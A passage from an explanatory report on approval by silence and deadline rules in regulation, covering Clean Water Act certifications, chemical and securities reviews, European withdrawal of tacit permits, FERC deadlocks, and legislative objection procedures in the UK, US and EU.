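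States found that they could restart the year by having the applicant withdraw and refile its request. The best-documented case concerns PacifiCorp, a power company that ran dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California. Its licence expired in 2006, and it kept operating on annual interim licences while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydropower, considered a new one. In 2010 the company, both states and several other groups agreed to work towards removing the lower dams. The agreement required PacifiCorp to withdraw and refile its requests as often as necessary to prevent a waiver. Each year the company withdrew and refiled them in a single one-page letter, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019).

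The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, was not a party to the agreement. In 2012 it asked FERC to declare that the states had waived their authority. FERC refused, reasoning that each letter was a new request with its own one-year deadline. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in January 2019. It found that PacifiCorp had never intended to submit a new request and that its existing one had been complete for more than a decade, so the states' "deliberate and contractual idleness" was a failure to act. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December, as Troutman's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Clean Water Act Section 401 Case* reports.

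Everyone who signed the agreement had a reason to prefer delay. The states retained influence over the decision, and the company kept running dams that did not meet modern environmental standards while the parties looked for money to remove them. The applicant did not want to use the right that the deadline gave it, so someone outside the agreement had to enforce the deadline. A silence rule that only the applicant could invoke would have had no effect here.

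The court ruled only on identical requests filed under a written agreement. It expressly left open how different a request must be to start a new one-year period, so a state could still hope that a changed map or an extra study would be enough.

According to the judgment, 27 of the 43 licence applications before FERC were waiting for a state's certification when the parties filed their briefs, four of them for more than ten years. FERC called it commonplace for states to hold up licensing in this way. Section 401 was therefore a frequent bottleneck even with a one-year limit, but the figures don't show how many of the 27 applications had passed the limit, or how many were waiting because the applicant had not finished its studies.

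### Refusing in order to beat the deadline

A state that cannot restart the review period can still issue a protective refusal, which is meant mainly to stop the deadline from producing an approval or, in this case, a waiver. Under section 401, this is usually a denial "without prejudice", which leaves the applicant free to apply again. California and other states have used such denials to gain time, according to Mondaq's *EPA Proposes Limitations to States Clean Water Act Section 401 Permitting Power*.

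Another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, had pointed to this option in 2018. New York's environmental department had argued that the year should begin only once it considered an application complete. The court held that the year begins when the state receives the request, because otherwise a state could keep asking for information indefinitely. It said the department could still avoid a premature decision by denying the request without prejudice or asking the applicant to withdraw and resubmit it. *Hoopa Valley* later ruled out much of the second approach.

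The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has now written a rule against these practices. EPA's *Updating the Water Quality Certification Regulations* (2026), the proposal published in January, set out a single list of what a request must contain, including the federal application, existing water-quality material that informed it, and a description and map of the discharges. States could no longer add their own items. They could ask for more information during the review, but asking would not pause the review period. The proposal also removed automatic extensions for public notice procedures and events such as natural disasters.

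The final rule, which EPA (2026) announced on 2 December, keeps the single checklist and bars states and tribes from asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit. It takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026), so it does not yet bind states.

Based on the model, some states will probably respond by refusing more often. In its proposal, EPA told states that they can cite an applicant's failure to supply necessary information in a denial. A denial blocks the federal licence for a pipeline or dam, so an applicant who expects one has a strong reason to offer a withdrawal before the state has to ask. The ban on asking for withdrawals will be hard to enforce if both sides understand that the alternative is a denial.

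Some of these refusals may be justified. A state that has not received the data it needs cannot honestly certify the discharge, and a refusal with reasons at least gives the applicant something to correct or challenge. Refusals are a problem when the state had the data but did not look at it.

Nobody seems to have counted how many refusals are protective. The evidence consists of lawyers' accounts, agencies' complaints and individual lawsuits, such as the Cambridge antenna case, in which the city denied an application as incomplete on the last permitted day. Dated records would allow a better estimate. If refusals cluster in the final days before a deadline, and most of the refused applicants are later approved with nearly the same application, the deadline probably caused many of the refusals. A cluster alone would be weaker evidence, since people often finish work just before it is due.

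### Limits on incompleteness notices and forced extensions

The evidence on repeated incompleteness notices, including those that pause the FCC's antenna deadlines, is also mostly anecdotal. Legislators have acted anyway, usually by requiring the authority to publish a list of required documents in advance and preventing it from asking for anything else.

A 2022 California law sets deadlines for cities to review the permits a housing developer needs after a project has planning approval, such as building, demolition and grading permits. A city has 15 business days to say whether an application is complete, and it can ask only for items on its published list. If it misses that deadline, the application counts as complete. The city then has 30 business days to review the application for a project of up to 25 homes, or 60 for a larger one. A city that misses these review deadlines violates state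 housing law, but the permit is not automatically approved.

The California Assembly Committee on Housing and Community Development's *AB 301* (2025) reports that such permits for buildings with five or more homes took an average of 377 days in 2023, after 323 days for planning approval. The committee took this as a sign that the 2022 law might not be working, which is possible. But many of those applications probably dated from before the law took effect, and the average may include months when developers were revising their plans. The figures, which also come from the cities themselves, show that permits were slow but don't measure the effect of the deadlines.

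Assembly Bill 301, signed on 10 October 2025, extended the time limits to state departments and added deemed approval if a department misses them. It passed with no opposing votes, according to PRIA's *Planning and zoning*, a summary by a legislation tracker. The law also bans forced extensions, in which an agency accepts an application only if the applicant agrees to give up the deadline. An applicant may still agree to an extension, and an agency may require one to process several permits together or conduct an environmental review.

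A ban on forced extensions is hard to enforce because a developer who needs the same department's approval for the next project may "agree" to extra time after a phone call that leaves no record. The law could discourage this by requiring agencies to publish how many extensions they obtain, since an office where nine in ten applicants agree to one probably gives them little choice.

Agencies also have other ways to gain time. They can pause the clock for an outside review if they notify the applicant within three business days, and can take longer if they find in writing that the project might seriously harm health or safety. They can also meet the deadline by returning a full set of comments instead of a decision, and the committee's analysis noted that the bill set no limit on how many revisions a department could request. Under the version it analysed, a corrected application after a denial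 would start a new review period. A department short of time could therefore return comments on day 29 and avoid both a deemed approval and a formal extension.

The single list is still useful, because it removes the easiest excuse. It cannot make the department read the application sooner.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

In 2016 the US Congress ended approval by silence for new chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that wants to make a new chemical has to notify EPA first. Before 2016, the company could start production after 90 days if EPA had not acted to stop or restrict it. EPA still has a 90-day limit, but even if it misses the deadline, the company can't start production until EPA makes an express finding on the chemical's risk.

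EPA typically met the 90-day limit for less than 10% of the new chemical reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022, according to *New Chemicals Program* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The National Law Review puts the number of these reviews at 1,163 and reports that 53% to 90% of them took at least 181 days, depending on the period. An industry association's count in Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process* is similar, with 28 of 399 reviews (7%) on time.

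This fits the model. When silence no longer means approval, EPA gets far less blame for missing a deadline than for clearing a chemical that later harms people, so files pile up instead of going through unread. But GAO's figures begin in 2017, and without comparable figures for earlier years, it is impossible to tell from them how much of the delay the new law caused. Older figures would also be hard to compare, because under the old rule the 90 days could end without a finding. EPA officials told GAO that the 2016 law greatly increased their work.

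Borst (2025) reports in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* that EPA blamed its missed deadlines on a lack of staff, whereas GAO blamed the lack of a standard review process. If the real problem is a lack of staff, bringing back approval by silence would mainly put unexamined chemicals on the market.

Companies now bear more of the harm from delay. GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers, 16 of which had experienced delays. Eleven said the process had harmed relations with customers, ten said it had affected them financially, and six said it gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. GAO did not check every claim, and 19 companies do not represent the whole industry. Still, the advantage for existing chemicals matters because a new chemical delayed in review may be safer than the one it would replace.

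Companies may also be filing fewer notices. EPA received 2,623 between the 2016 amendment and November 2024, or roughly 310 a year, but only 192 in the 2024 fiscal year. Slow reviews, weak demand or a shift towards exemptions for low-volume chemicals could explain the drop. EPA received 242 exemption requests in the same fiscal year.

These numbers don't show whether requiring an express finding does more to keep dangerous chemicals off the market. Chemical Processing also reports that PEER, an advocacy group, alleges EPA managers altered risk assessments to clear chemicals for sale. If that is true, requiring a finding does not guarantee a careful one. PEER's representative said 36 scientists handle the requests, which would make careful reviews within 90 days difficult whether or not the law treats silence as approval.

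### Securities filings in the 2025 shutdown

American companies that sell shares to the public usually choose to give up automatic approval. Before the sale, a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a registration statement describing its business and the offer. Under section 8(a) of the Securities Act, the statement takes effect after 20 days. Companies normally prevent this by including a "delaying amendment", a paragraph that stops the statement from taking effect until the SEC agrees. SEC staff then comment on the statement, and the company revises it until they are satisfied.

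During the 43-day US government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025, the SEC sent home about 90% of its staff. A company could still go public by removing the delaying amendment from its registration statement and waiting 20 days.

Wang, Pinnamaneni and Bee (2025), in *Taking the Plunge*, searched the two main forms that American and foreign companies use for such offerings and found 132 statements filed between 1 October and 6 November that were set to take effect automatically. The vast majority of filings on these forms kept the delaying amendment. About 73% of the 132 were amendments to earlier filings, which suggests many of the companies had already dealt with some SEC comments. Sixty-one filings, some of them also amendments, were for further share sales or resales by companies that were already public, which the SEC is less likely to review closely.

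Only 30 of the 132 were traditional initial public offerings (IPOs), and another 20 were IPOs of shell companies formed to buy a business. Most of these were small, and many were in niche markets. The count gives mixed support to the idea that applicants exploit the absence of a reviewer. Many of the filings came from companies with little to fear from a review, but investors might have wanted a regulator to look closely at some of the small newcomers.

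Most companies waited because automatic effect was worth less to them than the SEC's usual sign-off. They remained liable for false or missing information, and the SEC could still send comments or issue a stop order after the 20 days. "Unless you were really down to very few comments, there was a real risk," the lawyer Eddie Best told Bloomberg in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2025). This differs from the model, in which an approval by silence is worth as much to the applicant as any other.

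Price was another obstacle, because a company normally sets its share price just before the sale, but a registration statement that takes effect automatically usually has to include the price from the start. MapLight Therapeutics, the first company to list this way during the shutdown, fixed a price of $17 on 6 October and could not sell until late that month, according to IFR's *Eight US IPOs poised to break through government shutdown* (2025). On 9 October the SEC said it would not recommend enforcement against companies that left the price out, according to Fenwick's *SEC Allows Registration Statements to Take Effect During Government Shutdown* (2025). Navan, a much larger company, then went public with an ordinary price range and raised $923 million.

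In the 2018–19 shutdown, which lasted about five weeks, the same search found only 23 automatic filings, none of them known to have taken effect. *Government Shutdown Blues* (2025) reports that many companies put the delaying amendment back when the SEC reopened. The daily rate of automatic filings was about five times higher in 2025. The relaxed pricing rule probably helped, but the 2025 shutdown was also longer and the market for new shares was stronger, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

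The SEC also made the automatic route safer to use in 2025. In its October guidance, it had warned that staff might ask companies to restore the delaying amendment, but it dropped this warning from the guidance it issued after reopening (Goodwin, *Division of Corporation Finance Guidance on Operations After the Government Shutdown*, 2025). Staff confirmed that companies did not have to restore the amendment and that their registration statements would take effect after the 20 days (Morrison, *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements*, 2025).

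Companies that had kept the amendment joined a queue of more than 900 registration statements, and one lawyer expected most pending IPOs to slip into 2026. MapLight, Navan and Beta Technologies, which had gone ahead, were all trading below their offer prices by 21 November. But the average return on that year's American IPOs had fallen from more than 20% to 6.1% within a week, so the low prices may reflect a falling market rather than the missing review.

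## Court cases on revoking tacit approvals and protecting third parties

Holders of tacit permits, like the companies that waited for the SEC's sign-off, have reason to be cautious, because an authority that missed its deadline can often still revoke the permit and a neighbour can ask a court to annul it. The value of a tacit approval therefore depends on how long the authority and the neighbour have to act and how much the holder has built by then.

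### Withdrawal in Germany

Under section 42a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an application counts as granted when the deadline passes without a decision, if a specific law provides for this and the application is definite enough. German lawyers call this an approval fiction because the law treats the authority as having issued a decision it never made. The ordinary rules on appeals and when a decision becomes final then apply, as they do under the Bavarian version in Gesetze Bayern's *Art. 42a Genehmigungsfiktion*.

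A deemed approval replaces the missing decision but does not make an unlawful project lawful. The authority can therefore correct its mistake as it would with a permit it had signed. It can withdraw an unlawful decision under section 48 of the Act and revoke a lawful one under section 49. *Kontrolle der Verwaltung, insbesondere Widerspruchsverfahren, Rücknahme und Widerruf* (Mohr Siebeck, 2026) explains this distinction.

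*Rücknahme einer fingierten Baugenehmigung für Wohnbauvorhaben im Außenbereich* (2025), an interim ruling by Munich's administrative court (VG München), concerns a Bavarian landowner who lost a tacit permit this way. He had applied in October 2023 to replace a house in the countryside, where planning law allows few new homes. The deadline for a decision passed on 30 January 2024, which gave him a tacit permit. The district office, apparently unaware of this, refused the application on 28 March, and he sued. In March 2025 the office withdrew the tacit permit and ordered the withdrawal to take effect at once.

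The landowner argued that the legislature had deliberately let silence approve projects that break the rules, so an authority should need more than illegality to withdraw such a permit. The court replied that deemed approval is a purely procedural fiction. The house would have reinforced a scattered settlement, which planning law tries to prevent, and it stood 1.53 metres from the boundary instead of the required three. The court agreed that withdrawal is not automatic, but found that the office had weighed the owner's interests against the public's. The office had failed to hear him before withdrawing the permit, but it could still correct that error during the lawsuit.

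The office needed a separate withdrawal because its late refusal did not settle the matter. VG Regensburg's *Ablehnung nach Eintritt der Genehmigungsfiktion* (2025) confirms that an applicant can challenge a refusal issued after approval is deemed granted. The court left open whether such a refusal is unlawful or has no effect. An applicant should challenge it either way, since a bank or building inspector who sees a refusal is unlikely to look for an earlier approval by silence.

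### Fixed periods in France and Italy

French authorities have less time, because a provision of the administrative code quoted by the Conseil d'État lets them withdraw a decision that created rights only if it is unlawful and within four months of the decision. The same limit applies whether they cancel the decision retroactively or only for the future, which French law treats as separate steps. Revue générale du droit's *Sortie de vigueur des actes administratifs unilatéraux* (2020) notes that special legislation can set other periods. The three months for building permits described earlier are an example.

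Under Article 21-nonies of Italy's administrative procedure statute, an authority now has six months to annul an unlawful approval. It must also show a concrete, current public interest in annulment that outweighs the holder's reliance on the approval.

Annulment matters more in Italy because a late refusal has no effect. The Consiglio di Stato applied this rule strictly in judgment 7363 of September 2025, analysed in *Nodi irrisolti nel dialogo tra strumenti di semplificazione e istituti di partecipazione* (Tuccillo, 2026). A company in Friuli-Venezia Giulia applied for a building permit. The municipality found problems with the project and sent the notice that must precede a refusal. The company replied, and the municipality refused the permit, but only after the deadline.

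The municipality argued that its later silence could not count as agreement because its notice had already made its opposition clear. The court held that the notice only suspends the deadline and that preventing tacit approval requires a final refusal issued in time. Once the deadline passed, the municipality lost the power to refuse and could only consider annulment.

A year earlier, the same section of the court had ruled that such a notice did prevent tacit approval. It now attributed that ruling to the unusual facts of the earlier case, in which long exchanges marked by delay showed that the authority had not been inactive and the applicant had not acted in good faith.

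Tuccillo accepts the logic of the 2025 judgment but objects to its result, because the authority's only written reasoning is against the project and nothing in the file explains why the project became acceptable. She would prefer silence after such a notice to count either as a failure to decide, which the applicant could challenge in court, or as a refusal, since the applicant already knows the reasons.

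Her objection is strong if silence is meant to show the authority's view, since this municipality had already stated its view, but weaker if the rule exists to end the applicant's wait. If a warning letter were enough to stop tacit approval, an overworked office could send one for every file and then take as long as it liked. Treating silence after a notice as refusal would at least give the applicant something to appeal.

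### The applicant's certainty and the authority's mistakes

Suppose an unlawful tacit approval arises on 1 March. A French authority can generally withdraw it until 1 July, or until 1 June if it is a building permit. An Italian authority has until 1 September. A German authority has one year from when it learns of the facts that justify withdrawal, so the holder may not be able to work out the deadline.

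A short, fixed period for revoking approvals lets the holder borrow money and hire builders sooner, but it leaves less time to find a mistake in an application that nobody checked. Italy gives authorities the same six months to revoke a tacit approval as to revoke one that an official examined and signed, even though the official has already had a chance to catch mistakes.

The periods for correction also reduce the time that tacit approval saves. A French builder can start work two months after filing, but the authority can still withdraw the permit for another three months. A builder who starts during that time risks having to stop after laying the foundations, and avoiding that risk means waiting until five months after filing.

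Authorities keep more power against applicants who mislead them. According to Tuccillo, the Italian court held that the time limit does not protect someone who misdescribed the property's existing state, and that such a person cannot claim to have relied on the permit in good faith. This exception is sensible because the authority might have objected in time if the application had been accurate.

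German law reduces the conflict in another way, by requiring the authority to compensate the permit holder for losses caused by justified reliance on the permit. The authority can then stop a harmful project without leaving the permit holder to pay for the authority's mistake. But having to pay compensation might also discourage a poor municipality from correcting its mistakes. Reported cases cannot show how often that happens, because when an authority leaves an unlawful permit in place, the permit holder has nothing to challenge.

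### How a neighbour learns of a decision nobody made

Unlike a signed permit, a tacit approval produces no document that the authority can copy to the neighbours, and even the applicant may miss it. In VG Bayreuth's *Genehmigungsfiktion* (2024), an applicant for holiday flats did not notice at first that his approval had arisen.

In France, the builder must post a notice on the site, which starts the neighbours' two-month period to sue. In Germany, anyone whom the authority would have had to notify of an express decision can ask it to certify in writing that the approval has arisen. As the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Konzentrationswirkung der fingierten Genehmigung zur Änderung von Windenergieanlagen bei eingeschränktem Prüfprogramm* (2026) explains, the certificate proves the approval and its date, and a third party's time to appeal starts when they receive it. The holder therefore has good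 reason to make sure the neighbours get one. Italy's new automatic certificate is sent to the address in the application, so it does not by itself notify the neighbours.

All these notices come after the approval. California's former rule required notice beforehand, when a neighbour could still persuade the authority to act. Once the approval exists, the neighbour can only try to undo it, which usually means paying a lawyer.

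The date of a tacit approval can be uncertain even with a certificate. In the Bundesverwaltungsgericht case, a company had a permit for two wind turbines and applied in July 2024 to change the model. The authority certified that silence had approved the change on 28 August. The company argued for 15 August, or 20 August at the latest, and the lower court decided on 20 August after determining when the application was complete. In the Munich case, the district office dated the permit to 14 March 2024, which the court calculated was six weeks after the deadline. A six-week error could use up a large part of a French authority's four months.

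The turbine case also shows that one office's silence can remove the need for another's consent. The authority wanted the company to obtain separate consents, including one from the aviation authority. The court held that the company did not need them, because a deemed permit of this kind covers everything an express one does, including the building permit, and the legislature had limited the checks for small design changes to stability, noise and turbulence. The aviation authority would normally have had two months to respond, but the change was deemed approved after six weeks. The risk was smaller because the aviation authority had already agreed to the original turbines. Even so, the legislature added aviation to the checks in August 2025 and lengthened the deadline.

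### Reviewing an approval without reasons

The Munich court could decide whether the house was lawful without the district office's reasons, by comparing the plans with the planning rules and measuring the distance to the boundary. Review is harder when the law gives the regulator broad discretion, because courts then usually ask whether the regulator's reasons are sound, and a silent regulator has given none.

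American courts faced this problem with FERC, which regulates wholesale electricity. Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, a utility's proposed rate change normally takes effect 60 days after filing unless FERC stops it. FERC has five seats and decides by majority, so when one seat is vacant, a two-to-two split can last until the deadline and let the change take effect. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit held that it could not review a change that took effect this way, because the deadlocked commission had not acted, and that any unfairness was for Congress to fix.

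Congress did so in 2018. If the 60 days expire because the commissioners split two–two or because FERC has too few members to vote, the law now treats the failure to act as an order accepting the change, and opponents can challenge that order. Each commissioner must also put a written explanation in the record.

The first court ruling under this law, the Third Circuit's *PJM Power Providers Group v. FERC* (2023), concerned PJM, the grid operator for about fifty million people in the eastern United States. PJM runs auctions that pay power plants to be available in future years. In 2019 FERC ordered PJM to stop state-subsidised plants from bidding below a minimum price. PJM proposed a much narrower rule in July 2021, arguing that consumers were paying twice, once for the subsidised plants and again for those that won the auction instead. The commissioners split, and because FERC did not act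 on the proposal, the new rule took effect that September. Opponents asked FERC to reconsider, but it did not answer within 30 days, so their requests counted as refused.

Power plant owners argued that a court must always find a deadlocked commission's order arbitrary, because the commission has no reasons of its own. The Third Circuit rejected this because a request for review would then be enough to defeat any rate change that took effect by deadlock. State regulators wanted the court to decide for itself whether the rule was fair, but it instead applied the same deferential test it would have applied to a majority decision.

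The court took the reasons for the rule from the two commissioners who had supported it. In an 86-page statement, they explained that state energy policies had changed since 2019 and answered the main objections, and the court found this sufficient. Courts already used a similar method for deadlocks at the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. Legal Planet's *Reviewing Agency Indecision* (2023) calls it "a bit weird" to let half the commission speak for the whole when just as many members disagreed, but considers it the most sensible way to carry out Congress's instruction.

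This result is hard on the opponents, but less so than the alternative would be on the utility, which is entitled to change its rates unless FERC finds the change unlawful. The opponents failed to persuade a majority of the commissioners, and the court then deferred to the ones they had not persuaded. The method depends on reviewers who studied the proposal and wrote down what they thought, so it would not help a court reviewing a permit that nobody had read. The Third Circuit left open whether a single commissioner's views could be enough when FERC has too few members to vote.

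Even a well-documented deadlock can leave opponents unsure of their deadline. The D.C. Circuit's *Advanced Energy United, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023) concerned a new electricity trading platform in the Southeast that also took effect through a two–two split. The sixtieth day was Sunday 10 October 2021, and the utilities had asked for a start date of 12 October. FERC announced the outcome on 13 October. Opponents had 30 days to request a rehearing and filed on 12 November, 30 days after the announcement. FERC rejected the requests as late because its last day to act had been 11 October, but admitted that it had never explained how to count the time.

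Law360's *Advanced Energy United, Inc., et al v. FERC* (2023) reports that one judge complained at the hearing that FERC was making the matter exceptionally complicated. The court later sent the case back to FERC. A rule that counts the opponents' deadline from the day the authority publishes a dated notice would avoid most of this dispute.

### Acting before the work begins

A right to challenge a tacit approval is worth much less once the person holding the approval has acted on it. The withdrawal in the Munich case could still prevent the house because the owner had not started building. The court gave this as a reason for letting the withdrawal take effect during the lawsuit, since a finished house would be expensive and legally difficult to remove.

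Under the American electricity law, by contrast, neither a request for rehearing nor an appeal suspends the new rates. By the time the Third Circuit ruled, PJM's rule had been in force for 26 months. The court said that it had the power to restore the old rule, but that the disruption this might cause could justify a milder remedy, so an opponent may win the appeal without getting the old rule back.

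Legislatures could deal with this by requiring a pause between a tacit approval and the start of work, beginning when the neighbours and the authority receive a dated notice. Anyone could then object while a mistake was still easy to correct. The pause would also delay lawful projects, so its length should depend on how hard the work is to undo. Two months is a small delay for a building that will stand for decades, but it would double the 60-day wait to replace an antenna that a crew could take down in a day.

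## Parliamentary records on rules that take effect unless someone objects

Some legislatures already apply a similar waiting period to rules written by ministers and agencies. The rule-maker sends the text to the legislature, and the rule takes effect or stays in force unless the legislature objects within a fixed time. Their records show how often legislators object, and sometimes why an objection fails.

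### The British negative procedure

British ministers make much of the country's detailed law through statutory instruments, using powers granted by Acts of Parliament. Most instruments follow the negative procedure, which does not require Parliament's approval.

UK Parliament's *What happens to statutory instruments under the negative procedure* describes the steps. A minister signs the instrument and then lays it (formally presents it to Parliament). Either House usually has 40 days to annul it, not counting long breaks when both Houses are away. A member who objects tables a motion known as a prayer. If no one tables a prayer, or if it fails, the instrument stands. After the 40 days, MPs can still pass a motion to revoke the instrument, but that only prevents further action under it.

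A signed instrument can take effect before the 40 days are over. By convention, ministers lay it at least 21 days before it takes effect. *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24* (England, 2024) found that 17 of 291 instruments laid between November 2023 and early May 2024 broke this convention. Two of them, about an Abu Dhabi-backed fund's plan to buy the Telegraph, reached Parliament after they had come into force.

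Under the much rarer draft negative procedure, the minister cannot sign until the objection period ends, as UK Parliament's *Draft negative Motion (prayer) to stop the instrument becoming law rejected* explains. An objection therefore stops a rule before anyone has to follow it. England counted 12 of these drafts in the same six months.

Ministers lay roughly 500 signed negative instruments a year. UK Parliament's *Made negative All work packages* listed 4,186 of them by October 2025, and its record seems to begin in 2017.

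### Why Parliament almost never annuls an instrument

The House of Commons last annulled a negative instrument on 24 October 1979, when it accepted an Opposition motion against an order ending the price cap on paraffin. The House of Lords last did so on 22 February 2000, rejecting rules for elections to the Greater London Authority. Both appear in a list in Hansard (2002), Parliament's official record, with a note that the list may be incomplete. The government itself proposed two of the annulments in 1975, so not every annulment was a government defeat. UK Parliament's *Negative procedure* still gives 1979 as the latest case in the Commons, and the online record in UK Parliament's *Motion (prayer) to stop the instrument being law approved Business items* shows no successful prayer in the Lords.

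MPs object more often than this suggests. UK Parliament's *Made negative Motion (prayer) to stop the instrument being law tabled* lists 82 Commons prayers against 80 instruments between July 2017 and July 2025, or about 2% of the instruments laid. But UK Parliament's *Made negative Motion (prayer) to stop the instrument being law rejected* lists only 12 that MPs voted down. Since no prayer succeeded, most of the others cannot have been decided.

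The main obstacle to objecting is that the government, which makes these rules, also controls the Commons timetable. It usually finds time to debate a prayer from the official Opposition, but rarely one from a backbencher. It can also send the debate to a committee, and then does not have to give the full House time to vote.

In early 2023, MPs tabled prayers (motions to annul) against an instrument on trade between Great Britain and Northern Ireland and another that blocked a Scottish law on gender recognition. The objection periods expired in March before the Commons had debated either, according to the Hansard Society's *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system*. The House's silence was poor evidence that MPs agreed, because those who objected could not get a vote.

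Even if there is a vote, a government with a majority will normally win it. On 2 September 2024, MPs tabled a motion to annul regulations that ended winter fuel payments for all but poorer pensioners, and both Houses had rejected the challenge by 11 September.

Peers can get a debate more easily than MPs (Vangimalla and West, *Living on a prayer (motion)*, 2022), but they are reluctant to use their power to annul. According to the *Strathclyde Review* (2015), a convention since 1968 holds that the unelected House should rarely or never reject instruments, although not all peers accept it. The government ordered the review after the Lords refused to pass cuts to tax credits, and one of the review's options was to remove the Lords from the process altogether. Peers often choose a motion to regret, which records their dissent but leaves the instrument in force. UK Parliament's *Non-fatal motion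 (prayer) to object to the instrument tabled (House of Lords)* lists 123 of these non-fatal motions.

### Waiting periods in the United States

American "report-and-wait" laws also require an official body to notify the legislature and wait before acting. The Supreme Court sends changes to the federal rules of court procedure to Congress by 1 May. The changes can take effect from 1 December unless Congress passes a law to stop or change them. In 1973, Congress passed a law blocking the Court's new rules of evidence until Congress could write its own version.

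Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress of large arms sales and then normally wait 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and some other allies. Congress can block a sale by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019, Congress passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them.

Many older statutes let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision by its own vote. The Supreme Court ended this in *INS v Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives then voted to reverse the suspension. The Court held that this vote was a legislative act because it changed Chadha's legal rights. Under the US Constitution, such an act must pass both houses and go to the president for signature or veto.

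Report-and-wait laws survived because an agency that acts after the waiting period uses power an earlier statute already gave it. The wait gives Congress time to pass a new law, but Congress does not make law by staying silent. The Court had accepted this arrangement for court rules in 1941, and it cited that decision with approval in *Chadha*.

After *Chadha*, executive action could still proceed if Congress did not object, but one house could no longer block it alone. To stop it, Congress now needs either the president's agreement or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

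### The Congressional Review Act

In 1996 Congress applied this approach to federal agency rules in general through the Congressional Review Act. Agencies send their rules to Congress, and members have 60 legislative days to introduce a resolution of disapproval. As The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* explains, a fast-track process lets the Senate pass a resolution by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. If the resolution becomes law, the agency cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress specifically authorises it.

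American objectors are therefore more likely to get a vote than British backbenchers, but they also have to win over the president. The table uses counts from Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* and *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025).

| President | Resolutions signed | Resolutions vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton, from 1996 | 0 | 0 |
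| George W. Bush | 1 | 0 |
| Obama | 0 | 5 |
| Trump, first term | 16 | 1 |
| Biden | 3 | 11 |
| Trump, second term to 11 December 2025 | 22 | 0 |

All 42 successful resolutions became law within two years after a new president replaced one from the other party. A president is unlikely to sign a resolution against a rule his own agencies just wrote, but may be glad to remove one written under his predecessor.

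The Act makes this easier by letting Congress review rules again if they arrive late in a session. The Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning of the Congressional* estimated that rules submitted between 19 August 2025 and 3 January 2026 would get a second review period in 2026. After an election, the second review falls to a new Congress and sometimes a new president. An outgoing administration can protect its rules by finishing them earlier, so the prospect of an objection may change when an agency issues a rule without changing what the rule requires.

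The period for objecting also starts only when the agency submits the rule. If the agency never submits it, Congress can therefore still disapprove the rule years later, as it did in 2018 with guidance on car loans from 2013.

Between 1996 and March 2025, agencies issued over 109,000 rules and members of Congress introduced more than 500 resolutions of disapproval, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*. Before 2025, these resolutions had overturned only 20 rules, or about 0.02%. This low rate is weak evidence that Congress liked the rest. No resolution became law from 2002 to 2016, but 22 did in 2025, and the change of government is a much more likely explanation for that increase than a sudden decline in the quality of drafting.

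### EU delegated acts

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to give the European Commission power to add or change non-essential details. The law can provide that the Commission's resulting measure, called a delegated act, takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the national governments, objects in time. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not just of those voting, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against the objection. The Council needs a qualified majority.

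A typical clause, in *Delegated acts and implementing measures*, requires the objecting institution to give reasons. It also lets the act take effect early if both institutions say they will not object, so an urgent measure does not have to rely on their silence.

*A dearth of legislative vetoes*, published on LSE Blogs, describes the European Parliament and the Council as reluctant to use the veto, though its title conveys only that objections are rare, not exactly how many there have been. In September 2016, however, Parliament rejected the Commission's rules on the information sheets that firms give to buyers of investment products. The Commission revised the rules, and the EU delayed the scheme by a year. An objection can therefore improve a text without ending the project, and officials who expect one may make the same changes beforehand.

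### Whether anyone reads the instruments

Two common explanations for a low objection rate are that drafters anticipate objections and remove the cause, and that nobody looks at the instruments. British committees provide some evidence on both, because they examine instruments whether or not a member has objected.

The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments checks whether instruments are lawful and well drafted, but does not assess the policy. In *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* (April 2026), it reported examining 1,324 instruments in the 2024–26 session and drawing Parliament's attention to 138, or about 10%. The most common grounds were poor legislative practice (52) and defective drafting (49). In 21 cases the committee doubted that the minister had the power to make all or part of the instrument. Another 26 needed explanation, which does not necessarily mean anything was wrong with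 them.

All but one of the 138 instruments were either negative instruments or needed no parliamentary procedure. The exception was a draft under the affirmative procedure, which requires both Houses, or the Commons alone on some financial matters, to vote in favour. Such drafts made up about 30% of the instruments laid in 2023–24, so if problems were spread evenly across procedures, the 138 would have included far more than one.

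The committee attributes the difference to departments routinely sending affirmative drafts to its lawyers before laying them, so that they can correct problems early. This supports the first explanation, but only where a department knows someone will read the draft. The remote chance of annulment did not have the same effect on negative instruments. Departments may also take more care over a text that a minister has to defend in debate, so the early check probably does not explain the whole difference.

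A second committee, the Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, looks at policy. UK Parliament's *Considered by the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee* lists 6,619 instruments, of all procedures, that the committee had considered by early 2024. *Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee (SLSC) draws the special attention of the House*, also from UK Parliament, lists 392 that it had flagged as politically or legally important, or otherwise of public interest. That is about 6%, but the figure is approximate because the second list appears to end a year earlier.

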